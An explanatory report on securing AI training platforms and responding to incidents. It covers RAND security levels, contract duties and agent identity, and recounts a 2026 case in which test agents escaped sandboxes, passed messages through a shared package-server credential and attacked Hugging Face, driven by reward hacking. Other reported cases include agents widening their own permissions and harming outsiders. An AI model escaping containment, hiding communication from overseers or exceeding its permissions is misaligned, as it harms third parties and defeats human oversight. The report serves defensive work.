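# Security and incident response for AI training and deployment platforms

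## What an AI platform consists of and what can go wrong on it

An AI platform consists of the computers, accounts, networks and supporting software that an organisation uses to train, test and serve AI models. Securing one is mostly ordinary computer security, because stolen passwords and unpatched servers do the same damage at an AI developer as at a bank. The platform differs from other infrastructure in the software that runs on it. Many of its workloads (individual running jobs, such as a training run or a test) contain agents, which are AI models that can choose a series of actions towards a goal and carry them out using tools.

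In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, agents got out of the isolated environments that should have cut them off from the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face; according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they were mainly looking for solutions to the test.

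Three months later, the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cyber-defence agency CISA issued voluntary guidance for such events, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). US federal documents since October 2026 use "super intelligence" (SI) to mean AI, because an executive order of 29 September directed departments to replace the term. The new term implies nothing about how capable a system is, since NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* applies it even to plain predictive models.

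### One model's life on the platform

A model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. A training cluster produces them using thousands of specialised processors that work together on one job. The job reads training data from storage, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this for weeks. It periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, so that a hardware fault does not wipe out the whole run. At first, the model only learns to predict text. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grading program scores each attempt, and training shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. Many of these tasks involve using a computer, so the model must be given one to work on.

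That computer is a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the code inside it from reaching anything else. OpenAI described its sandboxes in unusual detail in its technical report on the July incident. Each run got its own container, a sealed-off share of a larger machine, with a command line, a browser, the programming language Python and a way to install software. Engineers controlled the network boundary separately from the container, and the rules depended on the task. Some runs were meant to have no internet access, while others could read web pages through a central cache. The containers installed software from an internal copy of the public package collections, so they didn't need to contact the public ones directly. Security engineers call these egress rules because they govern traffic leaving an environment. OpenAI says the rules balanced security against usefulness, given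 its understanding of the threat at the time.

Agents therefore run on the platform long before any customer uses them. They run there again when researchers evaluate what a model can do, often with fewer restraints than the public version has. OpenAI ran its hacking tests without the classifiers (filter programs) that block dangerous cyber work in its released models, to find out the most the models could do. So the least restrained version of a model tends to run inside the developer's own infrastructure. The Vanguard USA reported that CISA described the October guidance as aimed particularly at pre-release agents with reduced safeguards.

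When training ends, the weights go into storage as files, and even a large model's files fit on a few disks. Anyone who copies them can run the model on other hardware without the developer's filters or knowledge, and the developer cannot recall the copy. The serving system loads the weights onto processors and uses them to answer customers' requests, which engineers call inference. Everything customers type or upload passes through this system.

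Some customers want the model to act for them as well as answer. An agent that sorts a mailbox or updates a database needs a credential, which is a key, token or password that proves an identity to a system. The agent can then do whatever the credential allows. The old rule of least privilege, giving each identity only the access its task needs, applies to agents almost unchanged. In joint guidance published in May, CISA (2026), the NSA and their counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advised organisations against giving such agents broad or unrestricted access, above all to sensitive data and critical systems, according to HSToday's *CISA and Partners Release Guide to Secure Adoption of Agentic AI*.

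Nearly every workload in the sequence uses a few shared services. The package server provides software libraries. The secrets store keeps credentials, so that programmers need not paste them into code. The build system turns source code into the programs that run everywhere else on the platform, and the identity system checks who or what is making a request and what that identity may do. A diagram of the platform should include these services, which are easy to overlook, because each has connections that its users lack. For example, a sandbox with no internet access may connect to a package server that has it, and two sandboxes that cannot reach each other may both reach the same server. At OpenAI, many research workloads shared a single credential for the package server, and the agents in them used the server to leave one another messages.

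### What there is to lose

Most lists of assets to protect put the weights first, because they hold the result of the whole training effort in a form that a thief can use at once. In their October guidance, the agencies ask operators to pay particular attention to any way of copying the weights and any way of running the model without monitoring. The second matters because an agent that can start unmonitored copies of a model does not need to move the files.

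Algorithms, meaning the training code and the accumulated knowledge of what works, are harder to guard because some of that knowledge fits in a short document or in an engineer's memory. A competitor who obtains it still has to train a model but can do so with fewer failed attempts.

Data needs protection from more than theft. Someone who alters the training data can change the resulting model, and a test can become worthless if someone reads its answers. NIST says its planned controls for AI systems will address training and test data, weights and configuration settings. Configuration settings are easy to overlook, but a single wrong one can open a sandbox to the internet even when every other safeguard is in place.

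Customer data needs the same protection as in any cloud service, but it can be unusually revealing because people paste contracts, medical questions and source code into prompts. Computing capacity is also worth stealing, and an operator can lose it without theft. On 4 July 2026, for example, agents generated so much activity that OpenAI's package server went out of service.

A conventional security plan mainly covers threats to the organisation. A developer that runs capable agents also has to consider how its own workloads might harm people and organisations with no connection to the platform, and by late 2026 there were reported cases. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece on the October guidance, the co-founder of the security firm Mitiga counted roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that OpenAI, Anthropic,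 Google and Meta had disclosed between July and October. By his count, about half reached an outside party, including an Australian government health portal and US State Department forms. The proportion is rough, since it rests on his own reading of the disclosures and he sells security services, but even a much smaller one would be reason to include outside parties in the plan.

### Outsiders, insiders and agents

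Harm on an AI platform can come from an outside attacker, an insider, or one of the platform's own AI agents. Any of the three can steal model weights, but each requires different defences.

Outside attackers, such as criminal groups and foreign intelligence services, are the familiar threat. They have no legitimate access, so they must break in, for instance by stealing a credential or exploiting a flaw in an exposed server. AI has made them faster. The NSA (2026) warned in September that malicious actors use AI to automate the stages of an intrusion and take advantage of poor basic security practices. The defence is still to keep attackers out and detect those who get in.

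An insider already has access, so defences meant to keep outsiders out do little. The insider may be an engineer who copies weights before moving to a competitor, a contractor under pressure from a foreign government, or somebody careless. Organisations rely on least privilege, two-person approval for dangerous steps, logs, and, to a large extent, employees' fear of losing their careers or going to prison.

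An agent on the platform resembles the insider more than the intruder. Somebody started it on purpose, gave it a container, tools and often a credential, and expects to see it at work. When OpenAI's agents began leaving messages on the package server in May 2026, they used the credential they had received for installing software, and by OpenAI's account this step involved no vulnerability. A record of sign-ins would have shown a permitted user on a permitted service. (The agents did exploit vulnerabilities, including previously unknown ones, in other steps of the episode.) The third source is new because security monitoring looks for somebody without access gaining it, and with an agent that may never happen.

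An AI agent differs from a human insider in several ways. The threat of prosecution or dismissal does not deter it. An employee works at human speed, but participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Participants also warned that isolating one host may leave the rest of an agent's access intact, because an agent can have access to many tools and connected services at once, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

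An incident can happen without malice. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score, including shortcuts the grading program missed. Researchers call this reward hacking. OpenAI named it as a primary driver of the July incident, along with a tendency to persist with tasks that looked impossible.

How much to blame the models is disputed. Eric Brandwine, a senior engineer at Amazon, said in SC Media's *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox* that the episode had less to do with models going rogue than with the infrastructure and controls around them, and that security boundaries must lie outside the agent's reasoning, where the agent cannot override them. He seems clearly right about where the boundaries belong. The best evidence is in OpenAI's excerpts of the agents' reasoning, where one agent noted that attacking Hugging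 Face was arguably unauthorised, yet the intrusion went ahead. But weak controls explain only how the agents got out, not why programs with a narrow job looked for a way out, which OpenAI attributes to training.

### Cybersecurity incident, control incident, near-miss

The older term, "cybersecurity incident", means an event that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information. Somebody may read or change something they should not, or stop the system from working. For example, an intruder might trick an engineer into revealing a password and use it to copy a checkpoint. CISA used nearly the same definition for an exercise on AI systems, according to SecurityWeek, but included events that only "imminently" put a system at risk.

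NIST, NSA and CISA coined the term "SI control incident", or control incident for short, for the third source of harm. In a control incident, one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator has imposed to define the scope of the task or to ensure human oversight. The rules may be explicit or implicit, so an action can count even if the operator never wrote down a rule against it. Suppose an agent is assigned to repair a program but lacks permission to run the program's tests, so it edits the permission settings. If the restriction mattered, this is a control incident even though no data has left the platform and the repair may be good, because the agent removed a limit its operator had set without being told to.

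In that definition, the agencies use "uninstructed" for an action that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take. If an attacker hides an order in a web page and the agent obeys it (a prompt injection), the action counts as instructed, and the attacker is the source of the harm. The test is whether the agent departed from its task by itself, according to a legal analysis in the National Law Review. The analysis also distinguishes a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, the older term, in which a computer system or its information is the target.

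One event can be both a cybersecurity incident and a control incident. For Hugging Face, the July 2026 break-in was a cybersecurity incident, and its staff had to evict an intruder without at first knowing what the intruder was. For OpenAI, it fits the definition of a control incident, because the agents were instructed to attack the test software and went far beyond it. It was also a cybersecurity incident for OpenAI, because the agents compromised the company's own servers. Other control incidents are not cybersecurity incidents, because they don't make anyone's servers less secure. The agencies' examples include unauthorised financial transactions, unauthorised movement of physical machinery and unauthorised messages to outsiders. TechRadar's contributor cites a disclosure by Anthropic that one of its models had sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police.

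The agencies define a near-miss as an event that did not become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. For example, an agent might find a working administrator password in a log file and write out a plan to use it, but the run reaches its time limit before the agent can act. The operator now knows that the agent could get the password and was about to use it.

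The threshold for a control incident is much lower than for "loss of control", a common phrase in writing on AI risk. A control incident can last only a minute and harm no one. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) uses "loss of control" for situations in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences.

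The guidance is voluntary, though the National Law Review analysis predicts that its definitions will appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation. NIST has not yet updated its own handbooks to match. Its incident response guide, which Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) revised, addresses cybersecurity risk. MeriTalk reports that NIST now plans to update the guide and is considering two parts: one for cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems, and possibly a second for misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, because a technically secure system can still cause harm.

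## Deciding how much protection is needed and who provides it

No operator can afford the strongest safeguard on every machine, so somebody has to decide what each part of the platform must withstand. The decision takes five steps:

1. List the assets (weights, training code, test answers, customer data) and every workload that touches them.
2. For each one, name the attackers it must withstand, including insiders and agents.
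3. Choose a level of protection to match the strongest attacker on that list.
4. Turn the level into controls, which are safeguards specific enough for somebody to check. "Two people approve every copy of the weights" is a control, and "protect the weights" is not.
5. Give each control one owner, who may work for another company.

For the first step, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft, divides the computing side of an AI data centre into four zones. The computing zone contains the processors, and the data storage zone holds the data and models. Users and outside data come in through the access zone, and administrators run everything from the management zone. Going through each zone turns up assets that a list of models would miss. For instance, each server contains a small separate processor that lets administrators restart and reconfigure the server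 remotely. This processor works independently of the operating system, so an attacker who takes it over can get past many ordinary defences and may keep access even after the operating system is reinstalled.

### RAND's five levels

Steps 2 and 3 require a way to compare attackers. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, provides the scale that later work builds on. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted attacks into five categories by the attacker's money, skill, staff and prior access. Each security level, from SL1 to SL5, is the protection a system needs to withstand the matching category of attack.

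| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Some controls that first appear there |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor sign-in, least privilege, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights on servers only, never on staff laptops; compulsory outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | An interface to the weights that hinders copying; approval by several people for sensitive access |
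| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | A hardware limit on how fast data can leave weight storage; processors that shield the weights while in use (confidential computing) |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network for weights outside production use; protection equal to that for Top Secret intelligence |

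Each level includes the controls of all lower levels. RAND also asks for more independent layers of defence as attackers get stronger, because a capable state may already have a way through any one of them. SL3 has two layers, SL4 has four and SL5 has eight.

To decide which control belongs at which level, the researchers listed 38 routes for getting at the weights, in nine groups. They range from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, compromised suppliers and armed break-ins. For each route, experts scored from 1 to 5 how likely a single operation by each category of attacker was to succeed against an average technology company with SL1 defences. A control against a route generally first appears at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1. Eight of the routes scored 1 for the three weaker categories and higher for the strongest attackers. A company that has planned only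 for criminals may have no defence against those eight.

Spending more to defend against one group of attack routes does not make up for a gap in the defenses against another. For example, even perfect password security does not prevent a company from hiring a spy.

SL4 and SL5 are best read as informed opinion about what might work. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 controls would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

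RAND's original scale covers only model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends it to the techniques and know-how behind a model. It identifies 44 ways attackers could obtain these, and the experts consulted rated those that rely on people as highly feasible even for weak attackers. An engineer may give away a method in a casual conversation or a conference talk, which encryption can't prevent. The main control is therefore compartmentalisation, so that fewer people know a whole method and fewer machines hold it. At level 3, an organisation classifies its information by sensitivity, divides its network into segments and runs a programme against insider threats. At levels 4 and 5, researchers may have to work in isolated, shielded rooms and accept limits on travel and communication. A developer that thinks attackers mainly want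 the weights could, for example, choose level 4 for weights and level 2 for techniques.

### From a level to a list of controls

Engineers need specific instructions for reaching a security level. US federal agencies generally take theirs from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, according to the non-profit MITRE. Many entries contain blanks for the organisation to fill in. One, for example, requires an organisation to identify and authenticate certain devices before they connect, but lets it choose which devices. An overlay fills in such blanks for one kind of system and adds guidance, without replacing the original requirement. An overlay for AI might list the specialised processors that handle model weights, so that an unknown machine cannot join the cluster.

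SP 800-53 alone leaves gaps on a training cluster. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares SP 800-53 and other common standards with the needs of a data centre that trains frontier models. The standards mostly assume that the traffic worth inspecting crosses the edge of the network, where a firewall can examine it. In a training cluster, enormous volumes of traffic move between the processors inside, and ordinary monitoring tools may be unable to keep up. The report also finds too little guidance on protecting checkpoints. It advises operators to start from the SP 800-53 controls for high-impact systems and write down where these do not fit. Checkpoint storage and the management network should get the strictest protection available.

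NIST is working on official overlays for AI, which organisations will not have to use. It proposes five use cases: generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and security controls for AI developers. On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed the project Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). On that date, the project page offered a draft only for predictive AI, an annotated outline from January. There was no draft of the agent or developer overlays, which would matter most to the operator of an AI platform. NIST had aimed to publish a first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which ended in September.

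The outline also starts from a lower baseline than the foundation recommends. NIST (2026) assumed that an organisation already has the SP 800-53 controls for moderate-impact systems, though it invited readers to suggest alternatives. That baseline may suit a company that uses a predictive model to sort invoices, but a developer of frontier models has good reason to start from the high-impact controls.

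### What the highest level would take

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft overlay on SP 800-53 for RAND's top security level. It was written outside government for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project whose participants include security engineers from leading AI developers. The first version, of March 2026, covers only controls that take years to prepare, such as those for buildings and chips. It is meant to protect against an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts with several years and a budget of up to $1 billion.

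Their network has no connection to the outside world. It contains more restricted areas, called weight enclaves, where programs can access the weights directly. Only code that has passed testing and been cryptographically signed may run in an enclave, so nobody can experiment with new code there. Two people must approve any operation on the weights, and at least one of them must hold the highest of five in-house clearances.

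A physical limit on outgoing data slows theft even if every other control fails. Suppose a model takes up two terabytes and the enclave's outgoing link carries one megabit a second. A thief would need about six months to send the model out.

Some of the proposed hardware is not yet on the market, including AI processors that can block access even by the computer they sit in. Nvidia's Blackwell processors depend on that computer's main processor for part of this protection. Chip designers plan such features years ahead, so developers have to ask for them early.

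In RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), researchers narrowed the task to protecting models that have finished training. They propose purpose-built SL5 centres that run models for users. Three of the controls are:

- strict separation between the parts of the system;
- data diodes, which let data through in one direction only;
- formal methods, with which engineers prove mathematically that a critical component behaves as designed.

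In 2024 RAND wrote that SL5 was not yet achievable. In its August 2026 report, RAND holds that operators can build these centres today with proven technology, but they give up a good deal of flexibility because the software stays fixed and network connections and physical access are limited. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It would not suit most commercial services.

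Leading laboratories are probably well short of Security Level 5 (SL5). The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, an undated project page, puts current best practice at frontier developers below SL5 and predicts that, on the present path, developers will probably automate AI research before they reach it. At the lower levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that most frontier developers may already have many of the basic measures for protecting techniques. Both assessments are general impressions of the industry, and outsiders can't easily check them because companies have good reason to keep the details of their defences private.

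### Dividing the work among four parties

Cloud providers and their customers have long split the work of protection under an arrangement called shared responsibility. The provider secures the buildings, the machines and the software that divides the machines among customers, and the customer secures its own accounts, data and programs.

An AI platform often involves four parties with different interests. A developer rents machines from a cloud provider, an outside evaluator tests the model, and a customer connects the finished model to its own systems. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "trust dilemma" in shared data centres, where users want their data kept private, model owners want their weights kept safe, and the operator has to protect the machines from code that either might bring in. An evaluator adds a fourth interest, since it may need access to the model with its safeguards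 turned off.

The table below assigns each control to the party that can change the setting. The contract has to give the other parties a way to check it.

| Control | Owner | Contract term that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Locks, guards and destruction of old disks | Cloud provider | The provider meets a named standard and shows its audit reports |
| Server firmware and management network | Cloud provider | The provider installs security updates by a deadline and announces changes |
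| Clearing of processor memory between tenants | Cloud provider | The provider demonstrates it by test, or reserves machines for the developer |
| Weights and the keys that decrypt them | Developer | The provider and the evaluator hold no keys |
| Filters and logs on the served model | Developer | The developer states what it records, for how long, and what the customer can see |
| Egress rules of a test sandbox | Whoever runs the sandbox, developer or evaluator | Both sign a list of permitted connections and check it before each run |
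| The evaluator's accounts and staff | Outside evaluator | The evaluator vets its staff, and its access ends on a set date |
| Credentials and tools for an agent in the customer's systems | Customer | The developer describes the default permissions, and the customer approves any wider ones |
| Warning the other parties of an incident | Each party, for its own systems | Each gives notice within a set number of hours, names a contact and keeps its logs |

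The third row is included because a processor can expose one tenant's data to the next if its memory is not properly cleared, as Guo and Tomlinson point out. The egress row deserves the most attention during a joint test, because each partner may assume the other has closed the internet connection. For the last row, the law may require reporting sooner than the contract does.

SP 800-53 already has controls for writing such contracts. One requires the buyer to include its security requirements, the division of responsibility and the conditions for accepting the product. Another requires the main contractor to pass its security duties on to subcontractors. For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues add checks on suppliers further down the chain. They also have the buyer test a sample of AI processors before accepting a delivery, for example to confirm that the processors reject unsigned firmware. Testing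 is also useful at lower levels, because a supplier may not have done what the contract requires, such as closing a port.

### Three workloads at three levels

Suppose a developer runs a public chatbot, an internal coding agent and a test of hacking ability, each on a different model. The developer can set a different security level for each model, but every copy of a model's weights needs the same level, because a thief who finds one copy at SL4 and another at SL2 will take the one at SL2.

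The chatbot runs an older model. Anyone can download models of similar ability, so a thief would gain little from stealing the weights, and the developer therefore chooses SL2. It keeps the weights only on servers, logs sensitive access and pays an outside firm to test its defences. The customers' conversations are worth more than the model. SL2 does not cover insiders, so the developer adds a control from SL3 that requires a second person's approval before any employee can open a conversation.

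The coding agent runs the company's current commercial model and can read its training code. Competitors want both, and an employee or contractor could take them, so this workload needs SL3. Engineers and the agent use the model through an interface designed to return answers without exposing the weights. The developer compartmentalises the code so that the agent can read only the part its task requires. A person approves the agent's changes before they go live.

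The hacking test uses an unreleased model with its safeguards off. A foreign intelligence service could use that model as a ready-made hacking tool, so the developer chooses SL4. The developer keeps the weights in isolated storage behind a hardware limit on outgoing data, and uses confidential computing to protect them while the model runs. An outside evaluator runs the test by connecting to the model on the developer's platform, and never receives the weights. If it did, it would need its own SL4 storage, which few small organisations could build.

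These assignments depend on which model runs where. If the developer moved the unreleased model into the chatbot, the chatbot would also need SL4, which is much harder to reach for a service that must stay online for the public.

### The cost of the top levels

The usual objection to SL4 and SL5 is that they would slow research and cost too much. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed most about measures they expected to hurt productivity and collaboration. Some insisted on cutting the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone et al., 2025) warns that overly strict government requirements could limit innovation, shut out small firms and harm US competitiveness.

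The objection applies, for example, to training across several sites, which must exchange large amounts of data as training proceeds. The SL5 Standard requires any transfer between enclaves that exceeds the limit on outgoing data to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues concede that such training may be infeasible or may need very different methods, and they ask for evidence that could change the requirement.

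In reply to the general objection, they say that nobody has to work at SL5 yet. They want developers to prepare the buildings, hardware and staff by 2028 or 2029, so that a developer could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. They also apply the strictest rules only to the enclaves. Elsewhere on the isolated network, researchers can still try out new code quickly, and AI models can run experiments in confined environments. Finally, they have in mind a developer close to automating AI research, whose models they expect to produce more value inside the company than through sales to customers. That would make isolation less of a sacrifice.

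The reply is convincing about timing but less convincing about money, because a shielded building costs the same whether or not its owner ever makes the switch. Another question is who should decide, since the developer pays for the security but the public would bear much of the harm if somebody stole a dangerous model. A developer that considers only its own costs will tend to choose too little security.

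Mitch and colleagues studied seven US security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, whose founders believed that the market alone would not produce adequate safeguards. They describe four options for AI: binding law, a condition of sale to the federal government, industry certification, and voluntary cooperation. They expect binding law to give the strongest security and impose the heaviest burden.

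### When the threat is an agent already inside

RAND's researchers limited their scale to the theft, copying or imitation of weights, and deliberately left out tampering, outages and misuse through permitted access. The scale is therefore little help against an agent that attacks someone else's servers without touching the weights. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face this way in July 2026, and perfect protection of OpenAI's weights would not, by itself, have prevented it.

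Some controls against human attackers also work against AI agents. A network with no outside connection confines an agent as well as it excludes a spy. Two-person approval also works, as long as an agent cannot supply either approval. Background checks and restrictions on later employment are useless against an agent. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the first version of their standard has no controls specific to misaligned AI, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. They expect later versions to address the problem more directly.

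The mismatch is worse at lower security levels, because SL2 doesn't cover insiders. An operator might reasonably put an old model at SL2 because nobody would bother to steal it. But if the operator then gives that model tools and an administrator's credential, it can do a great deal of damage that SL2 was never meant to prevent. Any workload that contains an agent therefore needs a second assessment of what the agent could reach and harm, inside or outside the company, if it ignored its instructions. The operator should base the agent's permissions and network access on that assessment, even if the weights are worth very little.

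## Giving people, programs and agents identities and permissions

Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test in one of her company's code repositories. The agent has to read the code, run the test and save its changes. For each step, it sends a request to a service, which must first check who or what is making the request (authentication) and whether that identity is allowed to perform the requested action (authorisation).

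People prove who they are when they sign in, ideally with a small hardware key that they have to touch. A program can't do that, so people have traditionally pasted a fixed access key into a settings file for it. Many now set up agents the same way because it is quick. NIST's blog post on agent identity, *Back to the Future*, explains that such a key doesn't prove who is using it, often gives access to a whole service, and tends to turn up unprotected in files and logs. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used sign-in standard, told NIST that current practice in AI frequently violates basic security principles.

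### How a program gets a credential

A safer method is to check what a program is, give it a credential, and let the credential lapse soon afterwards. Two open standards cover most of this. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) gives running programs identities, and software called SPIRE puts it into practice. OAuth 2.0 governs what the holder of an identity may do at another service. For Maya's agent, the steps could be:

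1. **Registration.** The scheduler, which starts jobs on the platform, tells the SPIRE server to expect a run with a certain name, on a certain machine, from a certain container image.
2. **Attestation.** A SPIRE helper program proves which machine it is on, for instance with a key locked in the machine's security chip. When the run asks for an identity, the helper checks with the operating system which container the request came from. The run presents no password, so there is none to steal.
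3. **Issuance.** If the facts match the registration, the SPIRE server issues a certificate with the run's name on it. The run shows this to an OAuth authorisation server, which consults the company's policy and issues an access token. The token is a short signed message that gives the holder, the permitted actions, the service and the expiry time.
4. **Use.** The run attaches the token to each request. The repository server checks the signature and the details before it does anything.
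5. **Expiry.** After the stated time, every service refuses the token, and a run that is still working must get a new one.
6. **Revocation.** If something goes wrong earlier, the operator cancels the run's identity and the authorisation server stops issuing tokens to it.

In *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (NIST IR 8587, draft), Galluzzo and Regenscheid (2025) give detailed rules for the later steps. They wrote it for US federal agencies and their cloud providers, after attackers had stolen or forged tokens at major providers. Every token must name its audience, meaning the service that should accept it, and services must reject a token whose audience is missing or wrong, so a token for the code repository won't work at the package server. The draft recommends that access tokens last no more than one hour, and less where the risk is higher.

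The one-hour limit matters because services can keep accepting a token after its issuer has revoked it. Many services check a token's signature themselves without contacting the server that issued it, which is fast but means they don't learn of the revocation. Galluzzo and Regenscheid concede that immediate revocation everywhere is not always possible, and they rely on short lifetimes to limit the damage. They also point to two draft internet standards for notifying services of revocations faster.

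None of this helps if an attacker steals the key that signs the tokens, because they can then produce as many valid tokens as they like. The draft therefore requires hardware protection for signing keys on any system of moderate or high impact. It also recommends replacing the keys at least every 30 days when a cloud provider uses the same keys for several customers, every three months when each customer has its own, and every year for a system on the organisation's own premises.

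### Zero trust

NIST's SP 800-207, *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020), drops the old assumption that anything inside a company's network can be trusted. A component called the policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, wherever it comes from, and a policy enforcement point in front of the service carries out the decision.

On an AI platform, a job should not be able to read checkpoints just because it runs on the training cluster. The access decision can also depend on the circumstances of the request. Galluzzo and Regenscheid advise against granting access merely because a token is valid. If Maya's run presents a valid token for the repository from a machine the scheduler never assigned to it, the decision point should refuse the request.

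The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the May guidance from CISA and five other agencies, recommends making a new access decision for every request. To illustrate the danger of deciding less often, it describes a hypothetical company that uses an agent to sort customer support tickets and checks permissions only at start-up. When an attacker takes over a scheduling tool connected to the agent, the agent keeps relying on the old decisions and calls sensitive account functions. The attacker then reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds.

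If every request needs an access decision, work stops whenever the decision point is down. Checking every request is also impractical for the constant traffic between processors in a training run. A sensible operator would check a job's requests to services, such as a request for a checkpoint or a new credential, and use network isolation for other traffic.

### What an agent needs that other programs don't

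Attestation shows that the expected code is running. That code largely determines what an ordinary program will do, but an agent running exactly the code its operator installed can still do something nobody planned, because its actions also depend on the model's output. The six-agency guidance calls for agents to prove that they run unmodified code. This helps against tampering but gives little indication of what an agent will do next, so agents need tighter permissions than ordinary programs.

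The first requirement is a separate identity for every agent, with its own keys. On a platform that runs thousands of short jobs, it makes sense to give each run its own identity too. The log then shows which run did what, and the operator can cut off one run without stopping the others. When many workloads share a credential, as they did at OpenAI, the operator can't use the credential alone to tell them apart or to cut off just one.

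The agencies also want a registry of approved agents. Services refuse any agent or key that is missing from it, and the operator regularly compares it with the agents that are running to find forgotten agents and impostors. SCIM, a standard for creating and removing accounts across many systems, could help manage this access. When Maya leaves the company, for example, her agents should lose access the same day she does.

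Permissions should match the task. Maya's agent needs to read one repository and propose changes to it. It doesn't need to approve those changes or read the company's other code, even if a later task might require it. Booth, Fisher and colleagues at NIST ask how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need. One practical answer is to give the agent too few permissions at first and let it request more, with a person or another system deciding whether to grant each request.

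The agent must not make that decision. The agencies say that no agent should modify its own privileges. Agents should not create identities either, since an agent that can create a second agent with wider permissions has in effect widened its own. If Maya's agent needs a helper to run tests, it should request one from the scheduler. The scheduler gives the helper a subset of the first agent's permissions and an expiry time no later than the first agent's. It also records who granted what to whom, which the agencies call a grant chain.

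The same guidance advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An AI developer that lets agents work on its training code departs from that advice, so it has more reason than most organisations to follow the rest of the guidance.

### How an agent ends up with its user's full authority

The easiest way to let an agent help Maya is to run it on her laptop under her own account. The agent can then do everything she can, including approving code and opening her personnel file, even though she only asked it to fix a test. Its actions appear in the log under her name. NIST's post calls this arrangement common and convenient, but warns that it lets the agent impersonate the user.

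The opposite mistake is to give the agent more authority than the people who use it. The agencies describe an agent that installs software updates and can write to almost any file on company devices. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent applies the patch and deletes the logs, because its own permissions allow the deletion even though the employee's do not. Security engineers call a program misused in this way a confused deputy.

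Both mistakes have the same remedy. An OAuth extension called token exchange can produce a token that names two parties, the person and the program acting for them. The service can then allow an action only if three conditions hold:

- the person has the right to do it;
- the agent has the right to do it;
- the task requires it.

Suppose Maya may read and approve changes in 40 repositories. Her company lets coding agents read any of the 40 and propose changes, but never approve them. If the task concerns one repository, then under the rule her agent may read only that repository and propose changes to it. In the firewall case, the deletion fails the first condition.

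The agent never needs Maya's password or hardware key for any of this. In comments to NIST published by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, industry coalitions asked for agents to be able to act for a person this way, without exposing the person's main credentials.

A correct record of delegation doesn't guarantee that the person wanted the result. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on a news report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user. The assistant changed the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and it removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the assistant could not undo it. A perfect log would have shown that the assistant was acting for that user, but to prevent the removal, the booking system would have needed to refuse one customer's request to change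 another customer's place.

Standards for delegation still lag behind practice. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper published in February 2026, describes a possible NIST project to apply existing identity standards to agents. It imposes no requirements and consists mostly of questions, such as how an agent should prove its authority for a specific action, whether its identity should last for one task or permanently, and what happens when an agent combines several harmless pieces of data into something its user has no right to see. It lists SPIFFE and OAuth among the standards to try and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

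The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's (2026) conference talk *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The NIST centre in charge, the NCCoE, now offers a summary of the comments on its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* and takes further feedback on a rolling basis. The page still describes the project as a possibility. IR 8587 was still a draft when its comment period closed in January 2026, and the consultancy KPMG reports that additional guidance for AI agents will follow. An operator setting up agents now will therefore have to combine general token rules with the six agencies' advice.

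### Why a short life is not enough

The case for short-lived credentials is easy to put in numbers. Suppose somebody steals a credential and uses it for one action a second:

| Life of the credential | Actions before it expires |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 300 |
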